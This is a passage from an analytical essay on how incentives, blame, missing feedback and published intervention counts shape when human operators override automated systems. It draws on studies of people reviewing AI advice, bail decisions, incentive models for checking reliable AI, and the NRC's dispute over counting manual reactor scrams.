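Moving the threshold too little also does little harm. Expected value changes slowly near its maximum, so a person whose threshold is somewhat off has hardly any reason to notice. Zheng and colleagues' typical participant would have lost about 6% of the available points by ignoring the reward cue completely, and she lost 2 or 3% by moving a third of the way to the best threshold. Similarly, if the plant operator's threshold is half a degree off in either direction, an error of a factor of two in the likelihood ratio, the organization's loss rises by only about 8%. These small losses cannot fully explain why people responded so weakly to the reward cue, though, because ignoring the base-rate cue would have lost them a similar share of points, about 7%, and they followed it more than twice as closely.

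Misjudging the evidence would have a similar effect. Someone who overestimates how strongly a high reading indicates failure will think the required odds are reached at a lower reading than they are. When the best threshold is high, she will therefore set hers too low, even if she has the payoffs exactly right.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

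People miss more signals when signals are rare. Some of this is sensible, because rarity raises the optimal threshold, β*, so a good decision-maker would also miss more. It becomes a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does for a baggage screener or the plant operator.

Wolfe and colleagues followed this up in 2007 in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* and concluded that the threshold had moved without a change in sensitivity. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better threshold failed, but short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People kept the better threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona reported in *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009) that a larger reward for finding rare targets restored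 detection.

Some researchers question how much of the effect reflects a decision. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared in their task once searchers could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses by people who had got used to answering "no". We can infer little from those misses about how much evidence a searcher needs before answering "yes". An operator who has clicked "accept" four hundred times in a row may make the same slip.

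### People checking AI

People who review AI advice often override it too readily. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If we count rejections of wrong advice as needed overrides and rejections of right advice as unnecessary ones, d′ is about 0.4 and c is about −0.6, so sensitivity was poor and the threshold was low. People ended up right in about 52% of these disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

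Incentives can greatly change this behaviour. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept an AI's label or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer either way. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. The rate of acceptance without checking was 51% in the first group, 13% in the second and 20% in the third.

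Accuracy barely changed, at 64%, 63% and 65%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as significant on a weighted test, but a tenth of a standard deviation is too small for an ordinary test to distinguish from chance with groups of 60. The targeted bonus looks more useful on the images where people tend to beat the AI, since accuracy on those rose from 50% to 57%. Many participants also gamed the flat bonus by choosing to "solve" an image and then submitting the AI's answer. The experiment therefore cannot separate threshold from sensitivity, because choosing to solve an image is a decision to look at it, and the person may still agree with the AI afterwards.

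An interface can shift a threshold with no change in pay. Benk and Miller found that c dropped by 0.19 to 0.34 when an AI offered a recommendation, which is about as large as the effect of the threefold reward in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. When the AI helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer, c was close to that of people with no AI. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no more stable. This is evidence of a change in threshold, but not of a change in an override threshold.

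Thresholds can respond to a base rate only if people notice it. In their heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues told the 48 participants that the AI was 96% accurate. Its accuracy then deteriorated. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants directly about changes in the system, and only 37.5% said that its reliability had dropped. Half of all participants had to classify each heart sound alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in those judgments fell. In the last block, this group got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

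Participants' unaided accuracy stayed steady, so they probably had not become worse at hearing murmurs, and the change more likely came from how much weight they gave the AI. But Schlicker and colleagues report only accuracy, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the threshold for rejecting advice moved. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

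The direction of an error matters as well. In a randomised experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 that was attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was clearly 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair one if the proposal was attributed to a colleague, and 1.58 points away if it was attributed to an AI. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raises the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which the paper's abstract reports as 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, there was no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule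 out an effect of the same size.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh AI marks standing because they credited the AI with ability. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The experiment also cannot formally separate threshold from sensitivity, because every proposed mark was wrong and teachers had no correct ones to override. But the checklist showed teachers the right answer, so a higher threshold for correcting a harsh AI is a more natural reading than lower sensitivity.

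Language models that review other models also shift their thresholds. Across the five reviewers that Chen and colleagues tested, adding a detailed account of the checks behind a recommendation raised the rate of wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%. The criterion (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.59, while sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds.

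### How far a penalty is likely to move an operator

If operators respond to payoffs as Zheng and colleagues' participants did, they will shift their thresholds a third as far as the formula prescribes, measured on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold personal penalty for unnecessary overrides would then act like a roughly twofold one, and a hundredfold penalty like a roughly fivefold one. The tenfold penalty would raise the plant operator's threshold by 0.6 degrees, compared with 1.7 under the formula.

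But she may be too reluctant to override even before anyone penalises her. Her β* is close to 1 only because the rarity of failures and the expense of missing one cancel out. If she adjusts for three quarters of the rarity but only a third of the expense, her threshold is a likelihood ratio of about 6.8. The table compares her with an operator who follows the formula exactly. It again gives the value of her right to override as a share of the most she could save with the same gauges.

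| Operator's cost of an unnecessary override | Failures caught, exact response | Value of the right, exact response | Failures caught, sluggish response | Value of the right, sluggish response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 52% | 72% |
| 10 | 44% | 62% | 37% | 52% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 23% | 34% |

The sluggish operator's starting point is the least certain part of this, because it relies on extrapolating a result for threefold cues to odds of 99 to 1. If she responded to rarity as weakly as Healy and Kubovy's students, she would start with a threshold slightly below the best one. The penalty would still add 0.6 degrees.

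Operators facing very large penalties probably shift their thresholds by more than a third of the amount the formula gives. Zheng and colleagues' participants lost only a few per cent of their points by being sluggish, so they had little incentive to shift further. With a personal cost of 10, the sluggish operator in the table is also within 2% of her own best result. With a personal cost of 100, she loses more than she would by never overriding at all, and "leave it alone" is an easy rule to discover or to pick up from colleagues. The form of the penalty may matter too. Holstein and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour sharply for 3 pence when the bonus depended on what they chose to do as well as on whether they were right. An inquiry after every override, needed or not, similarly penalises the act itself, and could deter operators more than a third of the formula's shift would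 suggest.

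## Why the operator's costs differ from the organization's

The plant operator's personal costs of 10 and 100 have so far been assumptions. Few employers publish a fine for unnecessary overrides, so if operators face costs of that size, they probably come from less obvious sources. An operator may be penalized more for being wrong when the machine was right. Her best overrides may leave no evidence that they were needed. An employer who pays for correct results may give her almost no reason to keep checking a system that rarely fails.

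### Being wrong against the machine

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one. In their example, a judge can jail a defendant (safe) or release him (risky). For the plant operator, stopping the controller is the safe action and letting it run is the risky one. The organization loses c_I if she stops a sound controller and c_II if she lets a failing one run. The operator bears the same losses, plus an extra loss Δ whenever her mistake went against the recommendation.

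| | Organization's loss | Operator's loss if the machine recommends stopping | Operator's loss if the machine recommends carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a sound controller | c_I | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| Stops a failing controller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets a sound controller run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets a failing controller run | c_II | c_II + Δ_II | c_II |

Both extra losses are false-alarm penalties because they apply to unnecessary overrides. Δ_I applies when the operator stops a sound controller against the machine's advice, and Δ_II applies when the operator dismisses a true warning.

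Let p be the probability that the controller is failing, given everything she knows, including the recommendation. By the same comparison of expected values that gave β*, an operator with no extra losses should stop when p exceeds

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

If the machine recommends carrying on, an unnecessary stop costs her c_I + Δ_I, and the threshold becomes

(c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

With c_I = 1 and c_II = 100, an override requires a probability of failure of at least 1%. A Δ_I of 9 brings the plant operator's personal cost of a false alarm to 10 and raises the required probability to 9%. A Δ_I of 99 brings that cost to 100 and raises the required probability to 50%.

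A warning shifts her threshold the other way. If the machine recommends stopping, she stops when p exceeds c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II). A Δ_II of 900 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%. She must then be 99.9% sure that a warning is a false alert before she dismisses it, compared with 99% if she shared the organization's costs.

The extra loss Δ applies only to mistakes, so an operator who is certain that a recommendation is wrong will still override it, however large Δ is. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations at least as often when the extra losses grow, and that the organization never gains from this. The effect is larger when the evidence is noisier, which matches the earlier result that a penalty affects poorly informed operators most.

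They also prove that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. Their simplest example shows how the benefit disappears. The person and the machine each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the state is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, a person deciding alone errs 25% of the time. A recommendation based on whether the machine's number is above one half reduces this to 12.5%, provided she doesn't mind deviating from it. If mistakes she makes by deviating cost her three times as much as other mistakes, the error rate is 15.6%. As that cost grows without limit, the rate returns to 25%, because she copies the machine and ignores her own number.

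McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional and psychological reasons for this extra loss. In an audit or malpractice suit, a doctor has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice. A hiring manager can also explain a bad hire more easily if the algorithm recommended the candidate. The psychological reason is that someone who compares each outcome with what following the recommendation would have brought, and who feels losses more strongly than gains, behaves as if she faced the extra loss. This effect is probably small here. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ_I equals c_I, and the plant operator's required probability rises only from 1% to 2%. Raising it to 9% or 50% takes institutional penalties.

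McLaughlin and Spiess expect Δ_I to be the smaller of the two penalties, and set it to zero in the main version of their example. A doctor who orders an unneeded test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. At the plant, however, a lost batch is visible and has a price. A large Δ_I is therefore most plausible where caution causes a loss that somebody has to account for.

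The model also implies that if people are afraid to overrule one kind of recommendation, the algorithm's designer should usually make it give that recommendation less often. It may also help to offer no recommendation in borderline cases. If a "don't know" answer brings no extra loss, some policy of withholding recommendations does at least as well as the person or the machine alone. These results are theorems, and the paper does not test them on people.

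### Judges and jurors

The best field evidence comes from bail hearings. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. At first, a court officer could tell the judge over the phone whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but the risk calculation did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and in practice a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

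The recommendation gave no new information about the defendant to judges who already heard the risk level, yet release without money bail increased. For low- and moderate-risk cases, it rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, compared with the change for high-risk cases. Just below the cut-off for high risk, it rose by 6.2 points from 16%. If people used recommendations only as information, the recommendation should have had no effect on these judges.

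The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which complicates the comparison. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone added between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points near the cut-off, a relative increase of 30–40%. As a further check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could learn little from a "low risk" label for this group, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

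This supports the premise that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it, but it is weaker evidence for a penalty on overrides. In Albright's explanation, judges could blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. That reduces the penalty for a missed override, much as blaming the valve or the software did at the plant. Albright has only anecdotes as evidence that people also receive extra blame for deviating from a recommendation. In one, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man received low bail, out of line with his risk assessment, and later committed a lethal crime.

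Some judges may instead have followed the recommendation without thinking about blame, because it came from a statute and the legislature had made its wishes clear. But judges did not always follow it. After the change, more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants still had to post money or stay in jail.

Elections provide a closer test of a penalty for deviating. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares bail decisions before and after competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. A temporary rise in Δ_II would produce this pattern, since releasing a defendant against advice is most dangerous to a judge's career when an election is near. But judges who just wanted to look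 tough before an election might have behaved similarly.

Experiments with the public measure blame more directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which an AI advised a doctor on treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting it. Overriding the AI therefore attracted extra blame when it also meant departing from standard care.

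In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They blamed the radiologist for failing to act on a true warning, which corresponds to Δ_II. A radiologist who expects such jurors has a reason to follow up flags that she believes are false.

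Neither experiment covers someone who stops a system that is working properly out of caution. People sue over injuries, and an unnecessary stop at the plant injures nobody. The evidence from courts and jurors therefore gives the plant operator more reason to fear ignoring an alarm than pressing stop. If she faces a large Δ_I, it more likely comes from her employer than from the courts.

### Missing feedback

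Everyone finds out when a plant operator leaves a stuck valve alone. If she stops the controller in time, the vessel survives but the batch is lost, and nobody can tell whether she was right unless somebody opens the valve, because the harm that would have justified the stop never happened. A manager who has to log the stop may well record it as unnecessary, which would make any official count of interventions unreliable.

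Suppose the operator incurs her personal penalty whenever nobody can confirm that the stop was needed. With a penalty of 10, her β* rises only from 9.9 to 11, even if nobody ever confirms a needed override. With a penalty of 100, her β* doubles from 99 to 198 if inspectors confirm half of her needed overrides, and she catches 5% of failures instead of 10%. If they confirm none, stopping is as bad for her as a missed failure, so she has nothing to gain from pressing stop even when she is certain it is needed.

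Missing feedback can also hide how often the system fails. Without a penalty for false alarms, the operator stops 84 of the 100 failures in every 10,000 cases. If a failure is recorded only when it causes damage, the records include just the 16 she misses. If she took that as the base rate, she would require stronger evidence before overriding, more failures would get through, and the recorded rate would rise again. If she kept adjusting this way, she would end up catching about 67% of failures, and the override right would keep 90% of its value. Much of the error therefore corrects itself, but only because damage happens.

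In bail decisions, the missing evidence favors the cautious choice. A detained defendant cannot fail to appear or commit a new crime outside, so, as Albright notes, nobody can show that detention was a mistake. Judges do get blamed for releases that go wrong. Without proof either way, people assume that the stop at the plant was a waste but that the detention ordered in court was justified.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) work out what a supervisor can learn from partial feedback of this kind. In their model, a doctor sees a long series of patients and decides for each one whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. A machine also gives a recommendation, but the doctor doesn't know whether it is better or worse than she is. When they disagree, her current belief about the machine's quality determines what she does, and she sees whether it was correct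 only if she acts.

| Machine's recommendation | Doctor's decision | Does she learn whether the machine was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| Biopsy | No biopsy (override) | No |
| No biopsy | Biopsy (override) | Yes |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | No |

She updates her belief by Bayes' rule after each biopsy and leaves it unchanged after every other case. If she ignored the machine when deciding and only compared its advice with her biopsy results, she would eventually learn the truth. But when her belief affects her decisions, it also affects which results she sees, and this can stop her from learning the truth.

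Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor's machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, but she doesn't know whether she has this machine or a worse one that flags 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. While she trusts it, she biopsies everyone it flags. If 5% of her patients are ill, then out of 1,000 patients she biopsies 45 who are ill and 95 who are healthy. Each confirmed illness multiplies her odds that the machine is the better one by 1.5, but each clean biopsy divides them by 3, because the worse machine would flag healthy people three times as often. Her trust falls overall because she doesn't count the 855 healthy patients it correctly left unflagged, who are the strongest evidence that the machine is the better one.

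Once her trust is low, she relies on her own judgment again and biopsies some patients whom the machine had cleared. Those results show her that it was usually right, so her trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when illness is rare enough, a doctor with a machine that is better than she is never settles whether to trust it. She keeps returning to the machine and overruling it, which results in too many overrides. With the rates in the example, this happens whenever fewer than about 23% of patients are ill.

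When illness is common, she can make the opposite mistake and override too little. If the machine is the worse one and more than about 58% of patients are ill, confirmed illnesses among the patients it flags can keep raising her trust, while she never checks the ill patients it misses. She may end up trusting it permanently. When between 23% and 58% of patients are ill, she reaches the right conclusion about either machine.

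The plant operator's feedback is reversed. She learns the controller's true state by letting it run, and may learn nothing by stopping it. We can adapt the model by treating "let it run" as the action that reveals the truth and replacing the machine with a monitoring aid that reports whether the controller is sound. The controller is sound in 99% of cases, far above the 58% limit that applies if the aid has the same error rates as the machine it replaces. The danger would then be that she keeps trusting a bad aid and overrides too rarely. This is our extension of the result, and it assumes that nobody inspects the valve after a stop.

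These results come from a mathematical model, with no data on how real supervisors learn. The doctor in the model also ignores some useful evidence, such as how often the machine flags patients, which differs between a good machine and a bad one. In practice, she would also hear about some of the illnesses she missed. But the failures don't require her to be biased against machines. De Véricourt and Gurkan find the same pattern when she gives moderate extra weight to her own judgment, and ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* presents the work as an alternative to the usual explanation that people who overrule algorithms mistrust them.

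### Paying people to check a reliable machine

Even an operator who agrees with the organization about how bad each mistake is can have too little reason to look for mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in *The human-AI contracting paradox* (2025) that motivating people to check an AI's output becomes more expensive as the AI's errors become rarer. When the output is almost always correct, workers seldom find anything, so careful and careless workers get nearly the same results. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may then rationally choose to delay the AI, use it with no human check, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

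*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes the result. In its model, an AI errs on a share p of tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort raises the chance of catching an error. The employer cannot see effort, only whether the final output is correct.

A simple case that they use for illustration shows where the cost comes from. Let the worker's effort e equal the share of AI errors she catches, and let it cost her e²/2 per task. If the employer pays R for each correct output, a little more effort raises her expected pay by pR and her cost by e. She therefore chooses e = pR, and the employer has to set

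R = e / p

To get the operator to catch 80% of the AI's errors, the employer must pay her 8 per correct output if the AI errs on 10% of tasks, 80 if it errs on 1%, and 800 if it errs on 0.1%. Her effort costs her only 0.32 per task in each case. Nearly all of the pay is for outputs that the AI got right without her.

Yin and colleagues prove that for risk-neutral workers, any payment that depends linearly on correct outputs must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They then consider every accuracy-based payment rule in which more correct answers never reduce pay, including spot checks and whole-batch bonuses. The payment must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the proven minimum for risk-neutral workers rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, but its logarithm only triples. The general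 theorem therefore rules out cheap oversight of a nearly perfect AI, but it does not show that cleverer pay schemes would be unaffordable at realistic error rates.

The results also assume that pay can never be negative. If the employer could fine the worker, a fine of 80 for each uncaught error would produce the same 80% detection when the AI errs on 1% of tasks, and it would cost the worker only 0.16 per task on average. But the fine would have to grow as errors became rarer, and a worker cannot pay more than she has. The threat of dismissal works like such a fine up to a point, but it can also push an operator's β* too low, as harsh blame for misses did at the plant.

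As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong on a small share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays the worker a bonus b for each one she corrects. In the simple case above, she now chooses e = ρb, which does not depend on the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, she catches 80% of errors and earns an average bonus of 0.64 per task, whether the AI errs on 10% of ordinary tasks or on 0.1%. Making and checking the planted errors costs extra.

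Workers must not be able to recognise a sentinel without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output realistically or reusing real mistakes that somebody corrected earlier. In their experiments on election survey and protein data, a labelling scheme that combined sentinels with careful task selection cost about 70–80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. However, the experiments assume that workers respond to incentives exactly as the formula predicts, so they do not show how real workers would behave.

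The model also leaves out unnecessary overrides. A worker may miss an AI error, but she never changes a correct output to a wrong one. If she could, a bonus paid only on sentinels (planted errors) would encourage her to override too readily. On a yes-or-no task, she could collect every bonus by reversing every answer without reading anything. The employer would therefore also have to score her on outputs known to be right, for the same reason that a penalty for misses alone drives β* to zero.

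The payments may be lower if the AI's errors are concentrated in cases that people can recognise. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of tasks, and all the errors occur in a recognisable tenth of the tasks. Its error rate there is 10%, so paying 8 per correct output on those tasks is enough. That averages about 0.8 across all tasks, instead of 80. According to Wharton's summary, Bastani and Cachon similarly advise favouring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

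Other models add reasons why checking may stop. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers whose private costs of checking may not match the institution's standards. They find that a worker's best way of working can change abruptly. The lamp operator's behaviour had a similar tipping point. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers workers who misjudge how capable the AI is. Their effort depends on the error rate they expect, so an operator who thinks a system is safer than it is may stop checking too soon.

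Skill can decline too. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people gain skill by dealing with AI failures and lose it when they let the AI do the work. To keep their skill from falling, they must stay engaged on a minimum share of cases,

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning from failures and γ the speed of forgetting. A lower failure rate means a higher required share. For radiologists, the paper puts it at more than nine cases in ten. If checking a correct output also teaches something, the required share falls, but it still rises as the AI improves unless a correct output teaches just as much as a failure. In signal detection terms, an operator who loses skill this way has a lower d′, and no change to her payoffs will restore it quickly.

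Researchers have observed some of the behaviour these models assume. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. That may be sensible, since confident predictions are often right, and the finding does not show what it would cost to keep people checking. They also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar result from a study of hundreds of radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their average performance, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. A person can therefore check too little and still override too much when she does check, and paying her to look harder would address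 only the first problem.

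## Counting interventions at nuclear plants and in self-driving tests

A regulator that publishes how often operators intervene can discourage them from intervening, even if it never fines anyone. The count includes every override, whether or not it was needed, and managers who want a low count may pressure operators to intervene less.

The size of this effect depends on what the regulator counts. Suppose the chemical plant also has an automatic cut-out that stops every failing run the operator misses, but only after 100 units of damage. The operator's penalty for an unnecessary stop is still 1. Each stop that enters the published count adds a further penalty of 9, because her manager complains about it.

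| Stops that the regulator counts | Her β* | Failures she catches in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 84% |
| Automatic stops only | 0.91 | 85% |
| All stops | 9.9 | 44% |
| The operator's stops only | 10.9 | 42% |

When the regulator counts all stops, the operator's penalty for an unnecessary one is 10. Her penalty for a needed one is 9, but she would get the same penalty for the automatic stop that would follow if she did nothing. These two penalties cancel, which leaves a payoff ratio of 10/100. Counting only automatic stops gives her a slight incentive to act first, because that keeps a stop out of the statistics. The American nuclear industry and its regulator have argued since the 1980s about whether to count manual stops.

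### The 1989 letter about reactor scrams

A scram, or trip, is a rapid emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The plant's protection system can start one automatically, and operators can start one by hand, but only a manual scram is an override.

The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), began developing performance indicators in 1980, including the number of automatic scrams. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took up indicators a few years later and also tracked and published manual scrams. INPO's president, Zack Pate, objected in a letter of 8 September 1989. Taylor (1989) presented the letter to the NRC's commissioners, with a summary of the staff's reply, in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*.

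INPO had looked at 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams. NRC staff typically stated or implied that plants with many scrams should have fewer. In one assessment from March 1989, staff called for "added management attention" to the number of trips. In another, they treated a drop from ten scrams in two assessment periods to one in the next as a significant improvement. Pate feared that operators would come to see any scram as a black mark and hesitate to trigger one they thought was warranted. Technicians might also calibrate equipment less cautiously. He compared the NRC's pressure to the aviation regulator pressuring a pilot to take off.

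Pate asked the NRC to stop tracking manual scrams and to take performance indicators out of its plant assessments. INPO did not publish manual scram data, and it discussed its indicators mainly with senior executives. The purpose was to keep the pressure from reaching the control room, where a penalty for the company would also fall on the operator.

His evidence that operators had hesitated was weak. He reported several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram when conditions called for it, but conceded that the delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure on operators". He added that the NRC had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants involved. But 61% of the assessments in INPO's sample mentioned scrams, so we would expect to find the same emphasis at most plants where operators had acted promptly.

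The letter contains a better example, although it concerns a different count. An NRC regional office had pressed one station to reduce its backlog of maintenance work orders. Staff became reluctant to file new requests, and INPO's evaluators then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they noticed had never been entered in the system. The account covers only one station and comes from a critic of the NRC, but people there apparently did reduce a count by no longer reporting problems. A scram is harder to leave unreported, so an operator who wants to keep the scram count down has to avoid pressing the button.

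Automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988, and Pate credited plants with fixing the causes. If operators had been reluctant to step in, they would have left more shutdowns to the automatic system and raised this number, so the decline gives no sign of reluctance. Better equipment could still have hidden a small effect of hesitation.

INPO also had other reasons to object. Since the mid-1980s it had been urging the NRC to leave the indicators to the industry, partly so that utility managers could keep setting their own goals. INPO had also helped to start the pressure over scrams. Pate wrote in a 1985 letter that the NRC had been pushing harder on them, especially since his predecessor, Dennis Wilkinson, wrote to the industry about unnecessary scrams in early 1984.

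The NRC staff largely disagreed with Pate and thought his examples did not show "widespread misuse" of the indicators. They accepted that people could misinterpret such widely used figures, and planned to reaffirm the NRC's 1988 policy on them and issue clearer guidance. Taylor presented these plans as a response to possible misinterpretation and did not concede that the count had made operators less willing to scram.

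### The replacement that the NRC tested and rejected

The dispute returned in 2000, when the NRC introduced a new oversight process. One of its indicators counted unplanned scrams, including manual ones, per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about a year at 80% availability. Industry representatives again warned that counting manual scrams could lead operators to make less cautious decisions. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month pilot of an alternative, starting that October.

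The alternative counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns", which were responses to abnormal conditions that ended the self-sustaining chain reaction (criticality) and put the reactor into a shutdown mode within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes began when the crew or the protection system started to insert control rods or otherwise damp the reaction. The label no longer mentioned scrams, but an operator who pressed the scram button would normally still add one to the count.

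The notice also suggests that such a count can affect operators unevenly. The NRC calculates no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 hours of operation in the past four quarters, because a single shutdown could then move it from green, the best band, to white, the next. One shutdown in 2,400 hours is a rate of 2.9 per 7,000 hours, so the boundary must lie near 3. At a reactor that has run for a full 7,000 hours, the first shutdown of the year leaves the colour unchanged, but a third or fourth may not. If managers care mainly about the colour, the false-alarm penalty is usually small but jumps when the plant is near the boundary. Two equally skilled operators could then have different thresholds because one works at a plant that has had more shutdowns in the past year.

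The 13 pilot plants reported the same eight scrams under both indicators, according to the NRC (2002). Its staff then reviewed all 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 before the pilot, and found 13 that the replacement indicator would probably not have counted. A simple clarification of the rules would have included six of them. The joint working group of NRC and industry staff could not find a simple and effective clarification for the other seven.

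The pilot's matching results were weak evidence, because an indicator that misses 14% of scrams would still have a 30% chance of catching all of eight chosen at random.

The pilot also could not have shown whether the replacement made operators less hesitant. The NRC rated the pilot plants by the old indicator throughout, so their operators had the same reason to avoid a scram as before. None of the five evaluation criteria involved measuring how readily or quickly operators pressed the button. The NRC relied on reasoning rather than pilot results when it concluded that the new indicator would not resolve the worry about operators avoiding a "hit". The reasoning was sound, because a crew that feared adding to the old count would also have feared adding to the new one.

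The NRC thought the replacement indicator would probably make unintended consequences more likely. The 15-minute limit could have had this effect, since a crew could have kept an event out of the count by shutting down more slowly. In March 2002 the NRC kept the old indicator.

There is a good case for counting manual scrams. The NRC uses the indicator to track how often a plant has a problem that calls for a sudden shutdown, such as a turbine trip or a loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. These problems matter whether a person or the protection system shuts the reactor down. If the NRC counted only automatic scrams, a plant with alert operators would seem to have fewer problems than it had, and a crew could improve the figures by pressing the button just before an automatic trip. Counting only automatic scrams gives the operator in the table a good threshold,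 but it would give the regulator worse data. The NRC could avoid this trade-off by collecting data on manual scrams without letting them affect a plant's rating, although publishing the data might still put pressure on managers.

Manual scrams still count toward the main indicator. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written in April for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes that indicator as covering all unplanned scrams, "manual and automatic". Riti proposes to drop only a separate indicator for scrams with complications, which in 2007 replaced one for scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. He argues chiefly that the main indicator already includes every scram with complications. The industry is relying on a count that INPO once wanted the regulator to play down. The paper mentions worries about operators' decisions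 only as history.

Riti also points out that every unplanned scram brings at least a follow-up inspection. An operator who scrams would therefore still have an inspection to fear even if the NRC abolished the indicator.

The NRC does not seem to have acted on the proposal. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) records that the NRC "acknowledged receipt" of the paper on 23 April, and that it had dropped a planned comprehensive review of its indicators and would consider them case by case instead. The status of the industry's papers was still on the agenda for 23 July (NRC, *ROP Bi-Monthly*, 2026). The proposal would leave manual scrams in the main count, whatever the NRC decides about complicated scrams.

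### California's disengagement reports

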